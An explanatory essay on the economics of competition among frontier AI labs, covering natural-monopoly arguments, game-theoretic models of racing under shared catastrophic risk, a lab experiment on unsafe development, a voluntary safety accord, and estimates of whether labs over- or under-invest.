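Some legal scholars fear that the market will end up with only one or a few labs. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Training a model costs far more than using it to answer another question, so a second lab duplicates the large cost of training. They add that a popular model collects more data from its users, which helps its maker improve it and attract more users. They want governments to act early, for example by regulating prices or funding a public alternative.

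Goldstein and Salib reply that the fixed cost should be judged relative to demand. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million and cite speculation that GPT-5 cost $1 billion. OpenAI expected revenue of over $13 billion in 2025, and Goldstein and Salib estimate that answering users cost it perhaps $5 billion. On those figures, training costs too little to keep rivals out.

That comparison leaves out most of what a lab spends to stay in front, since $1 billion is a small part of OpenAI's $8.3 billion of research compute. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading labs lose money, mainly, they argue, because they invest in research and growth. But in Sutton's theory that investment grows with the market, so the fixed cost never becomes small compared with demand. His theory still supports their conclusion that AI need not become a monopoly. By the *S*/*n*² formula, a $300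 billion market has room for a second lab as long as competing costs no more than $75 billion.

Goldstein and Salib's other main argument is that following the leaders is cheap. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which performed far better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure omits the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure omits similar costs, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about the same price. They also cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. They write that railways would not have been much of a natural monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century.

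The railway comparison applies to customers who are satisfied with last year's model. A second railway line offers much the same journey as the first, but a lab that matches last year's model doesn't win the customers who pay for this year's. Falling costs therefore bring in more followers but don't necessarily increase the number of labs that can stay at the frontier.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data will entrench the leader. Labs now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, so good practice environments matter more than having many users. They note that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, before OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. They would leave the market alone for now, partly because the hope of some monopoly profit encourages labs to innovate.

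Even a lone lab might have to keep its prices low if rivals could enter at any moment. Polo explains that this threat works only if an entrant can recover its investment when it leaves. The United States deregulated its airlines in the late 1970s partly on that theory, since an airline can move its aircraft to another route. But established airlines kept the best airport slots and stayed dominant. A new frontier lab could not enter and leave so freely because it cannot recover what it spends on training. A company that runs a free model on rented chips could enter and leave more easily, but it would limit prices only for work that the free model does well.

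The OECD sees real competition among models today but expects the risks to grow. It points to labs that use AI to improve their own models, and to companies that own the cloud services their rivals depend on. Labs may also restrict access to their best models, which could weaken Goldstein and Salib's case because it depends on imitation staying cheap.

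## Racing when the technology may cause a shared disaster

In most of the contests so far, labs that raced too hard wasted only their own money. If faster development also raises the chance of a disaster that harms every lab, a lab that stays out of the race saves its training budget but would still be harmed if another lab caused one.

Suppose two labs each decide whether to spend $10 billion on a race to build a powerful new system. If either races, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each lab $400 billion. If no disaster happens, the winner earns $100 billion. If both labs race, they are equally likely to win. The table gives the expected payoffs to A and B in billions of dollars.

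| | Lab B abstains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A abstains | 0, 0 | −80, −10 |
| Lab A races | −10, −80 | −50, −50 |

If B abstains, A should abstain too, because racing alone has an expected loss of $10 billion. If B races, A expects to lose $80 billion by abstaining but only $50 billion by racing. There is therefore an equilibrium in which both labs pay to pursue a prize of negative expected value. The argument for racing has four premises:

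1. The rival will race whatever the lab does.
2. A disaster costs the lab the same amount whoever causes it.
3. The lab adds almost nothing to the danger by joining the race.
4. Its chance of winning is worth more than its training budget.

Given the first three, A faces the same expected loss of $80 billion from a disaster whether it races or not. That loss therefore cancels out, and A only has to weigh $40 billion of expected winnings against a $10 billion budget. It would make the same choice even if the disaster cost it $4 trillion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its account of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) on this cancellation.

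The third premise is the easiest to doubt. If A's entry raised the chance of disaster by more than about seven percentage points, A would do better to stay out. If the loss were $4 trillion, an increase of less than one point would be enough to make staying out better. The second premise also needs qualifying, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. A loss far greater than the lab's value affects the lab's budget only if the people in charge also count the harm to themselves or to others.

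A promise to share the prize would remove the reason to race if a lab that abstained could count on more than $37.5 billion of a successful rival's $100 billion. Each lab would then prefer to abstain whatever its rival did.

### Speed, safety and the number of labs

Models of this kind began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first AI, and a team that takes more precautions is less likely to cause a disaster but less likely to finish first. The race ends with the first success, so the danger depends only on how careful the winner was. They mainly studied how teams' precautions change when the teams know their own strength or their position in the race.

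In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) instead assumes that every lab develops a product and competes for customers under Tullock's formula. Looser restrictions make a product stronger, but a disaster happens if the least restricted product crosses an unknown threshold. A lab that is more careful than its rivals loses sales without making anyone safer. The labs therefore all choose the same level of restriction in any equilibrium where they do not randomise, even if some want to win much more than others.

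One such equilibrium always has no restrictions at all. A more careful one can exist only if the lab most eager to win does not want to loosen its restrictions further, which requires

*r* × (*N* − 1)/*N*² × *π*/(1 + *π*/*N*) ≤ *ε*

Here *r* is decisiveness, *N* is the number of labs, and *π* is the most eager lab's prize as a fraction of what it would lose in a disaster. *ε* measures the danger as the percentage fall in the chance of avoiding disaster when a lab makes the strongest product 1% stronger. If the prize is a quarter of the loss and *r* is 1, the left side is 0.056 for two labs, 0.051 for three and 0.038 for five. It therefore takes a greater danger to restrain two labs than five, because an extra lab makes it less likely that a small advantage will decide the winner. Doubling *r* doubles the left side, so even a small prize can lead to recklessness if a slight advantage wins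 most of the market.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about the number of labs. They assume that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, they devote more of it to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it does. In Polborn's earlier model, safety reduces a lab's sales but uses none of its budget. The later model suggests that competition could make training more dangerous even if the industry's total spending stayed the same.

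Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the market is above a critical size, firms race even though their expected payoff from achieving AGI is negative, as in the table. Below that size, the expected payoff is positive. An article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, gives Dziuda's explanation: staying out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe, so it has little to lose by competing for the prize.

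In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it has opposite effects on the danger above and below the critical size. According to the Harris School, more resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work while also progressing faster. A limit on compute could therefore increase the danger in a race between a few labs.

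### How far two firms push the frontier

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange to introduce their model of two firms that each decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology.

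In the model, only advances at the frontier are dangerous. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning money from what they have built. If a firm's rival has already stopped, developing a little further raises all the firm's future profit by some percentage but risks losing all of it. The firm therefore continues as long as the growth rate of its profit exceeds the hazard rate of a disaster.

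If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, every equilibrium lies between two limits. The frontier advances at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never left the starting point, and no further than a firm would take it while always believing that its rival was about to stop. The firm in the second case is too optimistic, because it expects every advance to put it ahead. When even that firm would stop, each real firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

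The table uses values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. A year of development raises the profit available to a firm by 0.3 log points, and a firm with a one-year lead gets 73% of the market. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows by 0.4 log points a year.

| Where development stops | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| If the firms always split the market equally | 1.0 | 22% |
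| Lower limit with competition | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit with competition | 3.5 | 78% |

For these values, Fudenberg and Koh compute an equilibrium in which both firms go to the upper limit. With a constant yearly training budget, each would spend about three and a half times as much as firms that always split the market equally. But the model leaves out the cost of training, which would give real labs a reason to stop sooner.

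### Knowing that a rival has stopped

A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. In another example, further development would raise a firm's profit by 0.5 log points a year, its rival's progress would reduce it by 0.25, and the hazard rate is 1 a year. With a discount rate of 10%, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium if firms take more than 15 years on average to detect that a rival has stopped. With faster detection, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still rather stop second, so they may overshoot the upper limit, though by less as detection gets faster.

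Distrust makes stopping harder. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If each puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%, the figures above give three cases:

- If detection takes more than 2.3 years on average, the firms may stop together at once or race until disaster strikes. Both are equilibria.
- If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium.
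- If it takes less than seven months, a firm can gain by stopping first. With an average delay of one month, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 38%.

Faster detection can do harm because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops when it should. If detection is faster still, a firm can risk stopping first, since a rational rival will soon see that it has stopped and follow. An 8% chance matters here only because the assumed danger is so high. With a hazard rate of 1 per year, a firm that keeps racing has a 63% chance of disaster within a year.

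These results assume that the danger ends when development stops. If the existing technology stays dangerous, a firm's restraint depends on how fast the danger is growing, not on its current level. Firms that already face a severe danger may even race for longer, because they have less future profit to protect. The upper limit also assumes that stopping is permanent. If firms can resume, they may race beyond it, though the threat of resuming might also support an earlier stop.

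### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan quantifies the harm from competition in the three-lab race to build AI that surpasses human scientists. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. A higher share improves its chance of winning the commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research to reduce the danger. In the model, the labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of disaster when they race, and in 69 months with a 6% chance when they follow a common rule that maximises their combined payoff.

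The labs race faster than the common rule would allow because they are competing for the prize and because each lab counts only its own share, here a third, of the harm from the danger it creates. Gan measures both motives by how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard rate summed over the whole race) before a lab will accept it.

Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate. A lab that counts only a third of the danger requires three times as much, or 0.75 points. The contest adds another 7.5 points, because a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by about 8.3 points.

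| Motives to race | Share of compute spent on capability | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The contest, and counting a third of the danger | 50% | 75% |
| Counting a third of the danger, without the contest | 0.33% | 12% |
| The contest, while counting all the danger | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest's share of the danger depends on which motive Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction from removing both motives. If labs first start to count all the danger they create, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards provides only the remaining 39%. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the motives multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every benefit of speed, including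 a better chance of winning the prize, were three times as large.

The 69 months is a result of Gan's model, but the 18 months and the 75% chance of disaster are assumptions he takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and sets the contest's strength so that they choose that share. Because the other motives are too weak to explain so fast a race, the contest was bound to look important. If the chance of disaster is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average contribution falls to 44%.

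Under the common rule, labs spend almost nothing on capability, partly because the model omits revenue from customers during the race and the benefits of better AI to users. It also omits any harm from a disaster beyond the labs' own losses. A planner serving everyone might therefore choose a faster or slower pace.

More labs also speed up this race. It takes 28 months with two labs. With four, it takes under 15 months and the chance of disaster is 81%. Each new lab brings its own compute, whereas in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms divide a fixed total.

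The models also differ on how much one cautious lab can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to safer development can lead rivals to slow down and leave every firm better off. In Gan's example, if one lab adopts the common rule alone, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of disaster falls to 57%, about a quarter as far as it would fall if the rule bound all three labs. A lab that expects such a weak response has little reason to cut its training budget alone, but it may still support a rule that binds everyone.

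### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. The analysis covered 338 online participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved that player forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

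The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the fraction of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 points with a maximum risk of 10%, but only 7 with a maximum of 90%.

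Participants often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The rival's behaviour mattered more. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the participant would choose Unsafe next. Participants who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker because the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so confirming them would require a new experiment.

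In contest theory, a rival that falls behind often spends less because it has little left to gain. Participants in the experiment had no such reason to hold back, because they earned more in every round by moving faster instead of having to pay for it. The experiment therefore suggests that a lagging lab might take more risks with safety, but not that it would spend more on training. The danger was also private, so the experiment did not test whether people race because they would suffer a shared disaster anyway.

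### The accord and limits on capability

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. A lab therefore gains as much as before from outspending its rivals on capability research.

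The accord could still reduce the danger if it led labs to do more safety work. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its compute lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 54%. But the labs also raise their capability share from 50% to 75%, which leaves no compute for customers. Real labs need revenue, so they would probably keep some compute for customers. Better safety could still lead them to spend more on capability, because a month's delay would then prevent less harm.

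Audits could also help labs learn whether rivals have slowed down, which matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the accord does not require companies to publish the results or agree on when to stop.

A stronger agreement could set a series of limits on model capability and require a lab to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. If the limits bound every lab, they would reduce the reward for spending on capability more than the accord does, because a lab at a limit would gain little from a larger training run until it had the safeguards to go further. The labs would still race to each limit, and the first one allowed past it would gain a head start, so some of the competition in spending would move from capability to safeguards.

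Limits of this kind would also need a reliable measure of capability. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But reinforcement learning can make a model better at a task without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore lead labs to redirect their training budgets instead of cutting them, much as they would pay extra to get around a chip quota. A lab could also pull ahead while nominally staying within the limit, so its rivals would have little reason to trust its published figures or to slow down because of them.

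## Whether AI labs spend too much

Economists who estimate whether AI companies overspend mostly leave out the risk of disaster and consider only whether the benefits justify the spending. Research at BIS finds that companies in the AI race invest 1.5 to 3 times as much as they should, while Zhang and colleagues find that labs invest too little in improving their models. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark, which may be a lone firm, a cartel of all the labs, or a planner who also considers the effects on customers and bystanders.

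### What a lone lab would spend

In the two-lab example, a lone lab chose the smallest budget because it would win anyway. A real monopolist would still gain from improving its model, since buyers pay more for a better one. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, combine this motive with scaling laws to derive how a monopolist's best training budget changes over time.

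They assume that the price of a token depends on the AI model's quality *q* and on the number of tokens sold, *t*:

Price = *ωf*(*q*) − *δt*, where *f*(*q*) = (1 − *q*^(−*γ*)) / *γ*

The constant *ω* sets how much buyers value quality, and *δ* sets how quickly the price falls as the lab sells more. Each buyer has a minimum quality below which the AI model is useless to them. The important constant is *γ*, which measures how quickly new buyers become scarcer as quality rises. At *γ* = −1, the most that buyers will pay rises linearly with quality. At *γ* = 0, *f*(*q*) becomes the natural logarithm of *q*, so each doubling of quality adds the same dollar amount to the price.

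Quality comes from making the AI model larger and training it on more text. By Hao and Merrill's figures, doubling quality takes about ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, so about 100 times the compute, unless methods improve. A larger AI model also costs more per token to run. The monopolist balances these costs against the higher price it can charge for better quality.

Hao and Merrill compare their theory with trends that Epoch AI published in May 2026. The compute used to train leading models was growing fivefold a year, the compute that a dollar buys was growing 1.37-fold, and better algorithms were tripling what a lab could do with the same compute. With *γ* = 0, which they treat as a reasonable default, a monopolist's training budget should grow at most 4.1-fold a year, so they conclude that the actual growth is too fast. The actual growth would be optimal if *γ*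 were about −0.77. Doubling the quality of an already good AI model would then raise the price buyers will pay by about 70%, so demand would barely flatten as quality rises.

The comparison mixes units, because the 4.1-fold limit applies to dollars and the fivefold growth is in compute. Each dollar buys 1.37 times as much compute as it did a year earlier, so a fivefold increase in compute costs about 3.6 times as much, which is below the limit.

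Hao and Merrill's conclusion still holds after this correction because their limit is only a loose upper bound. Solving their equations directly for *γ* = 0 shows that the optimal budget grows by roughly the same dollar amount each year, rather than by the same factor. Growing spending 3.6-fold is optimal only if *γ* is about −0.8, close to their own figure. Rapid growth in training budgets therefore makes sense for a monopolist only if buyers' willingness to pay rises almost as fast as quality.

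Hao and Merrill quote Altman's claim that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". They doubt that this is well defined, but a *γ* below −1 would express something similar and justify faster growth. Their theory leaves out the possibility that better AI speeds up improvements in chips and algorithms.

Other assumptions point towards lower spending. If chips stopped improving, the ceiling would fall to between 3-fold and 4.7-fold a year, and fivefold growth in compute would then require five times the spending. If labs ran out of training text, better chips would reduce the optimal budget, because the monopolist would train an AI model of the same size for less money.

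These results all concern the growth of the budget rather than its size. A lab that now spends a tenth of the best amount, and whose budget grows 20% faster each year than that amount, could continue for twelve years before it overspent. Hao and Merrill also leave out competition, so they cannot show how much of the present growth comes from rivalry. A rival would give a lab another reason to spend, but would also force it to share revenue and charge less.

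### Taking from rivals and giving to buyers

Competition adds a gap between what a lab gains from a better AI model and what society gains. Part of the lab's new profit comes from its rivals, an effect economists call business stealing, and the lab ignores their losses. But an improvement is usually worth more to buyers than the extra they pay for it, and the lab ignores this unappropriated surplus too.

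Suppose a lab can choose either, both or neither of two projects, each costing $10 billion. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| Project | Lab's extra profit | Rivals' lost profit | Buyers' gain beyond what they pay | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly better coding model | 15 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| A model for a new scientific use | 8 | 2 | 9 | 15 |

The lab builds the coding model, because it earns $15 billion from a $10 billion project, but doesn't build the scientific one. A planner would build only the scientific model. A cartel would build neither, because the labs' combined profit would rise by only $3 billion from the coding model and $6 billion from the scientific one. The same industry can therefore spend too much on some projects and too little on others.

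Michael Spence showed in 1976 that a firm may not make a worthwhile product because it cannot collect enough of the product's value to buyers as revenue. In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986), Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston weighed this effect against business stealing, in which a new firm takes sales from its rivals. Too many firms enter when products are nearly identical, because each ignores the sales it takes from the others, but too few may enter when buyers value variety.

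Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) applies a version of this argument by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which each innovation destroys the profit from the previous one. It argues that AI labs replace their products before society has fully used them. But buyers can keep using an older model while it remains on sale, and they usually switch because they prefer the new one. The waste is in spending another large training budget on a small improvement, as in the coding project above.

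### A race for a few dominant positions

The largest published estimate of overspending comes from *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper released in July. In its model, firms compete for a few dominant positions, and each commits capital without counting the harm to the others. The paper bases the model's parameters on company accounts and disclosed deals. It finds investment of about 1.5 times the efficient level in a conservative baseline, and about three times that level where demand is less elastic, meaning sales respond less to a lower price. If these figures are right, between a third and two thirds of the investment is excessive.

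Companies spend less when more of them can win a dominant position. *The AI investment race* cites a 1996 model by Derek Clark and Christian Riis that uses Tullock's formula to choose several winners, one after another. Suppose five companies compete for prizes worth $300 billion in all, with *r* = 1. Together they spend $240 billion if one company takes everything, about $203 billion if there are two equal prizes, and $157 billion if there are three. With two prizes, a company that misses the first can still win the second, so it gains less by outspending its rivals.

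An example shows why inelastic demand makes overinvestment worse. Three companies build computing capacity and sell all of it at the market-clearing price, so each company's share of revenue equals its share of spending. The elasticity in the table is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Each row sets the cartel's spending at $100 billion for comparison.

| Elasticity of demand | Cartel spends | Three rivals spend | Planner who counts buyers spends |
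|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $100 billion | $223 billion | $316 billion |
| 2 | $100 billion | $278 billion | $400 billion |
| 1.33 | $100 billion | $433 billion | $635 billion |

When demand is inelastic, extra capacity mostly lowers the price, so the companies' combined revenue grows little. A cartel would hold capacity back, but each rival builds more because the others bear much of the lost revenue. But buyers gain from the lower price, and a planner who counts that gain would build more than the rivals do, whatever the elasticity of demand.

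Competition for market share therefore does not by itself make investment excessive for society. Investment can be excessive only if the measure of social benefit leaves out some of the customers' gain, or if some of the capital produces little of value. Rungcharoenkitkul's model includes one source of such losses, since AI hardware is specialised and companies that fail have to sell it cheaply. But part of the seller's loss is a gain for the buyer of the hardware, so society loses only to the extent that the equipment ends up idle or in a less valuable use.

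BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its annual report, uses the same research but makes its choice of measure clearer. It defines net economic surplus as revenue minus capital expenditure and debt service. This is close to the cartel's measure because it excludes any benefit to buyers beyond the price they pay.

The chapter considers total AI capital expenditure of between $2 trillion and $4.5 trillion over 2025 to 2030. For comparison, BIS cites a projection of $3 trillion to $4 trillion by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. The chapter compares a scenario in which AI delivers all the revenue that companies expect with one in which productivity is half as high and some of the financing collapses. The net surplus shrinks as companies commit more, and it can turn negative in adverse scenarios.

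Suppose, for illustration, that the sector will earn $5 trillion in today's money if AI meets expectations and $2.5 trillion if it falls short, however much the sector invests. If it invests $2 trillion, it gains $3 trillion in the good case and $0.5 trillion in the bad one. If it invests $4.5 trillion, it gains only $0.5 trillion in the good case and loses $2 trillion in the bad one. If extra capacity also raised revenue, the net gain would fall more slowly as investment rose, or might grow at first.

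Debt can increase investment because lenders bear part of the loss. Suppose a data centre costs $80 billion and will be worth either $120 billion or $20 billion, with equal probability. A company using its own cash would expect to lose $10 billion and would not build it. If the company could borrow the whole $80 billion without paying extra for the risk, its shareholders would gain $40 billion in the good case and lose nothing in the bad one. Lenders who understood this would charge more or refuse. The BIS warns that companies poorly disclose the terms of many AI financing deals, which makes it harder for lenders to judge the risk.

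Rungcharoenkitkul adds that companies borrow partly to commit early and gain a head start. In so-called circular deals, a cloud company buys shares in a lab, and the lab promises to buy computing power from the cloud company. These deals have a similar effect because they let the lab commit to more compute than its revenue would support. But shared ownership could also restrain the race. A company that owned 20% of a rival would bear $1 billion of the loss if it took $5 billion of profit from that rival.

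*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans and Chatbots* makes a stronger claim than the BIS research. This 2026 paper compares companies training AI with people paying for education in the hope of reaching the top of their field. In many versions of its model, each company invests as much as it can afford, and for most of them the investment does not pay off. The paper notes that Google planned to spend $185 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, while its cash flow in 2025 was $165 billion. A company expecting rapid growth in demand might also spend more than its current cash flow, so these figures do not show whether Google is spending to win a race or to meet expected demand.

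### The case that labs spend too little

Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, using the same data on buyers' choices with which they measured how fast AI models lose revenue. They estimate that the profit a lab takes from rivals (business stealing) is about 0.74 of the benefit it gives buyers without being paid for it (unappropriated surplus). A planner therefore values an improvement in capability 17% more than the lab does.

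These numbers come from a logit demand model. Suppose three leading labs each have 27% of sales, and the remaining 19% go to other AI models that earn their makers no profit. Each lab sets the price that maximises its current profit, a practice Zhang and colleagues call static pricing. If one lab improves its model slightly, it can raise its price and still sell more.

Let *s* be a lab's share of sales. For every dollar of profit that a small improvement brings the lab, buyers gain 1 − *s* dollars beyond what they pay. Rivals lose a fraction of the buyers' gain equal to

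the sum of *s*ⱼ / (1 − *s*ⱼ) over all the rivals *j*

With two rivals at 27% each, the rivals' combined loss is 2 × 0.27/0.73, or 0.74, times the buyers' gain. If the improvement earns the lab $10 billion, buyers gain $7.3 billion and the two rivals lose $5.4 billion. The net benefit is $11.9 billion, so in this simplified case the planner values the improvement 19% more than the lab does.

That 19% equals the share of purchases that go to none of the leading labs. When the leading labs are equal, the formula always makes the planner's extra valuation equal to this share. If 40% of purchases went elsewhere, the planner would value an improvement 40% more than the lab does, and if the leading labs had all the sales, the two values would be the same.

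If the labs are equal, the method's assumptions about demand and pricing rule out a finding that they overvalue an improvement. The data determine only how much the labs undervalue it. This weakens the finding as evidence against overspending, although the size of the undervaluation is still informative if the assumptions hold.

The result can differ when labs are unequal. Suppose one lab has 60% of sales, another has 20%, and the remaining 20% go elsewhere. A planner would value an improvement by the large lab 30% more than that lab does, but would value an improvement by the small lab 40% less than the small lab does. The large lab earns a high profit on each sale, so it loses a lot of profit whenever a customer switches to the small lab. Even in this model, a small lab may therefore spend too much to catch up with a dominant one.

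Zhang and colleagues hold rivals' strategies fixed when they compare the two effects. In the example with three equal labs, if the other two respond by making the same improvement, each lab gains only about $3.3 billion, instead of the $10 billion it would gain by improving alone. If the improvement costs each lab $10 billion, the three together lose about $20 billion. But buyers gain about $27 billion, so society still comes out $7 billion ahead.

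Matching therefore hurts the labs without removing the benefit to society. But if rivals were about to make the same improvement anyway, buyers gain only from getting it sooner. If a rival gives up instead of matching, as in some of the races with head starts, later progress may be slower and prices higher. Estimates for one release at a time cannot show whether the whole race is too fast.

The estimate also rests on OpenRouter's buyers, who are mostly software developers and switch between models unusually readily. It leaves out any benefit to the developers' customers beyond what the developers can charge them.

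### Why the estimates disagree

Rungcharoenkitkul's BIS research counts the capital that companies put into the AI boom, much of which pays for data centres, while Zhang and colleagues consider improvements in AI models. The BIS multiple of 1.5 therefore does not apply directly to a lab's training budget. A company could build too many data centres while giving its researchers too little compute for training. It could then raise its training budget without adding to capital expenditure by moving chips from serving customers to research.

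The result depends even more on whose gains are counted. In the example with three equal labs, one lab's improvement raises its own profit by $10 billion but the labs' combined profit by only $4.6 billion, which is the value a cartel would place on it. A planner would value it at $11.9 billion.

Scaling laws can turn these values into rough budgets. If each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of capability, the benefit of the last dollar is inversely proportional to the budget, so the best budget is proportional to the value of an improvement. Suppose a lab that considers only its own profit spends $10 billion.

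| Yardstick | Value of the improvement | Best budget | Actual budget compared with the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own profit | $10 billion | $10 billion | 1.0 times |
| All the labs' profit (cartel) | $4.6 billion | $4.6 billion | 2.2 times |
| Profit and buyers' gains (planner) | $11.9 billion | $11.9 billion | 0.84 times |

The cartel's multiple of 2.2 falls within the BIS range of 1.5 to 3, although it comes from the same assumptions that imply labs spend too little from society's standpoint. The match may be a coincidence, since the two calculations cover different investments, but it still shows that both findings could be correct if they concern different questions. The budgets are approximate because they assume that market shares stay about the same and a real cartel would also raise prices.

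Whether labs spend too much also depends on whether spending enlarges the market. In a contest with a fixed prize, extra spending is wasteful by the cartel's standard. In the demand model that Zhang and colleagues use, better models attract buyers from outside the leading labs and also benefit existing buyers. Hao and Merrill also let quality attract new buyers, but they count only the monopolist's profit. More research could therefore still benefit society, even if budgets are growing too fast for a monopolist, as they find may be the case.

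In the BIS model, companies respond to each other's commitments, and the rush to invest early adds to the excess investment. Zhang and colleagues instead value one improvement while holding rivals' plans fixed. Their calculation can show that an extra improvement is worth more to society than to the lab, but not how much the labs would spend once all of them had responded.

Better measurements could narrow the disagreement, especially of how much new business an improvement brings to the industry, as opposed to business taken from other labs, and how much more than the actual price buyers would have paid. Data on capital spending don't measure either one. Large losses would not prove that labs spend too much, since the three labs in the example lost $20 billion on an improvement that benefited society.

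### What research in other industries suggests

Most earlier evidence suggests that firms spend too little on research. In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1998), Jones and Williams linked estimates of the return on research to a theory of economic growth and concluded that the United States should spend at least two to four times as much on research as it did. The main reason is that others can use a new idea without paying its inventor its full value.

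Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen tried to separate this benefit from business stealing in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), which studied American companies between 1981 and 2001. They compared the kinds of technology that companies patented to find out which could learn from each other, and the industries in which companies sold their products to find out which competed for customers.

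Companies can use similar technology without selling similar products, so Bloom and colleagues measured the two kinds of similarity separately. They found that research by companies with similar technology tended to help a company, while research by companies selling similar products tended to reduce its market value. The benefits were larger overall. They estimated that research had an annual return of about 55% for society, compared with 21% for the company doing it.

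AI research benefits others besides the lab that does it, since ideas leak from one lab to another, and companies outside the industry use the models to improve their own products. The static calculation by Zhang and colleagues leaves out what rivals learn, and including that learning would strengthen the case that labs spend too little.

But the leading labs have unusually similar technology and products. When one lab learns from another, it often uses what it learns to compete for the same customers, and the labs may duplicate much of each other's work. The average return across thousands of American companies is therefore weak evidence of the value of a large training run when two other labs have already attempted a similar one.

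The older estimates also can't be used to set a target for AI budgets. Multiplying OpenAI's $8.3 billion of research compute in 2025 by two to four would give $17 billion to $33 billion. But OpenAI's planned spending on all compute has roughly tripled since then, so its research budget may already be in that range. Whether that budget is still too low depends on the value of the next improvement, which can't be estimated from older industries.

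Shortages weaken the comparison further. BIS reports growing bottlenecks in electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. If suppliers cannot produce more for a year or two, larger budgets mostly raise prices and move scarce equipment between users. An extra dollar then buys society less research than the average return suggests, although higher prices may encourage suppliers to expand later.

Harm to bystanders could outweigh the whole estimated shortfall. In the example with three equal labs, the benefit to others exceeds the loss to rivals by only $1.9 billion. If a disaster would cost people outside the lab $10 trillion, raising its probability by about 0.02 percentage points would cancel that difference.
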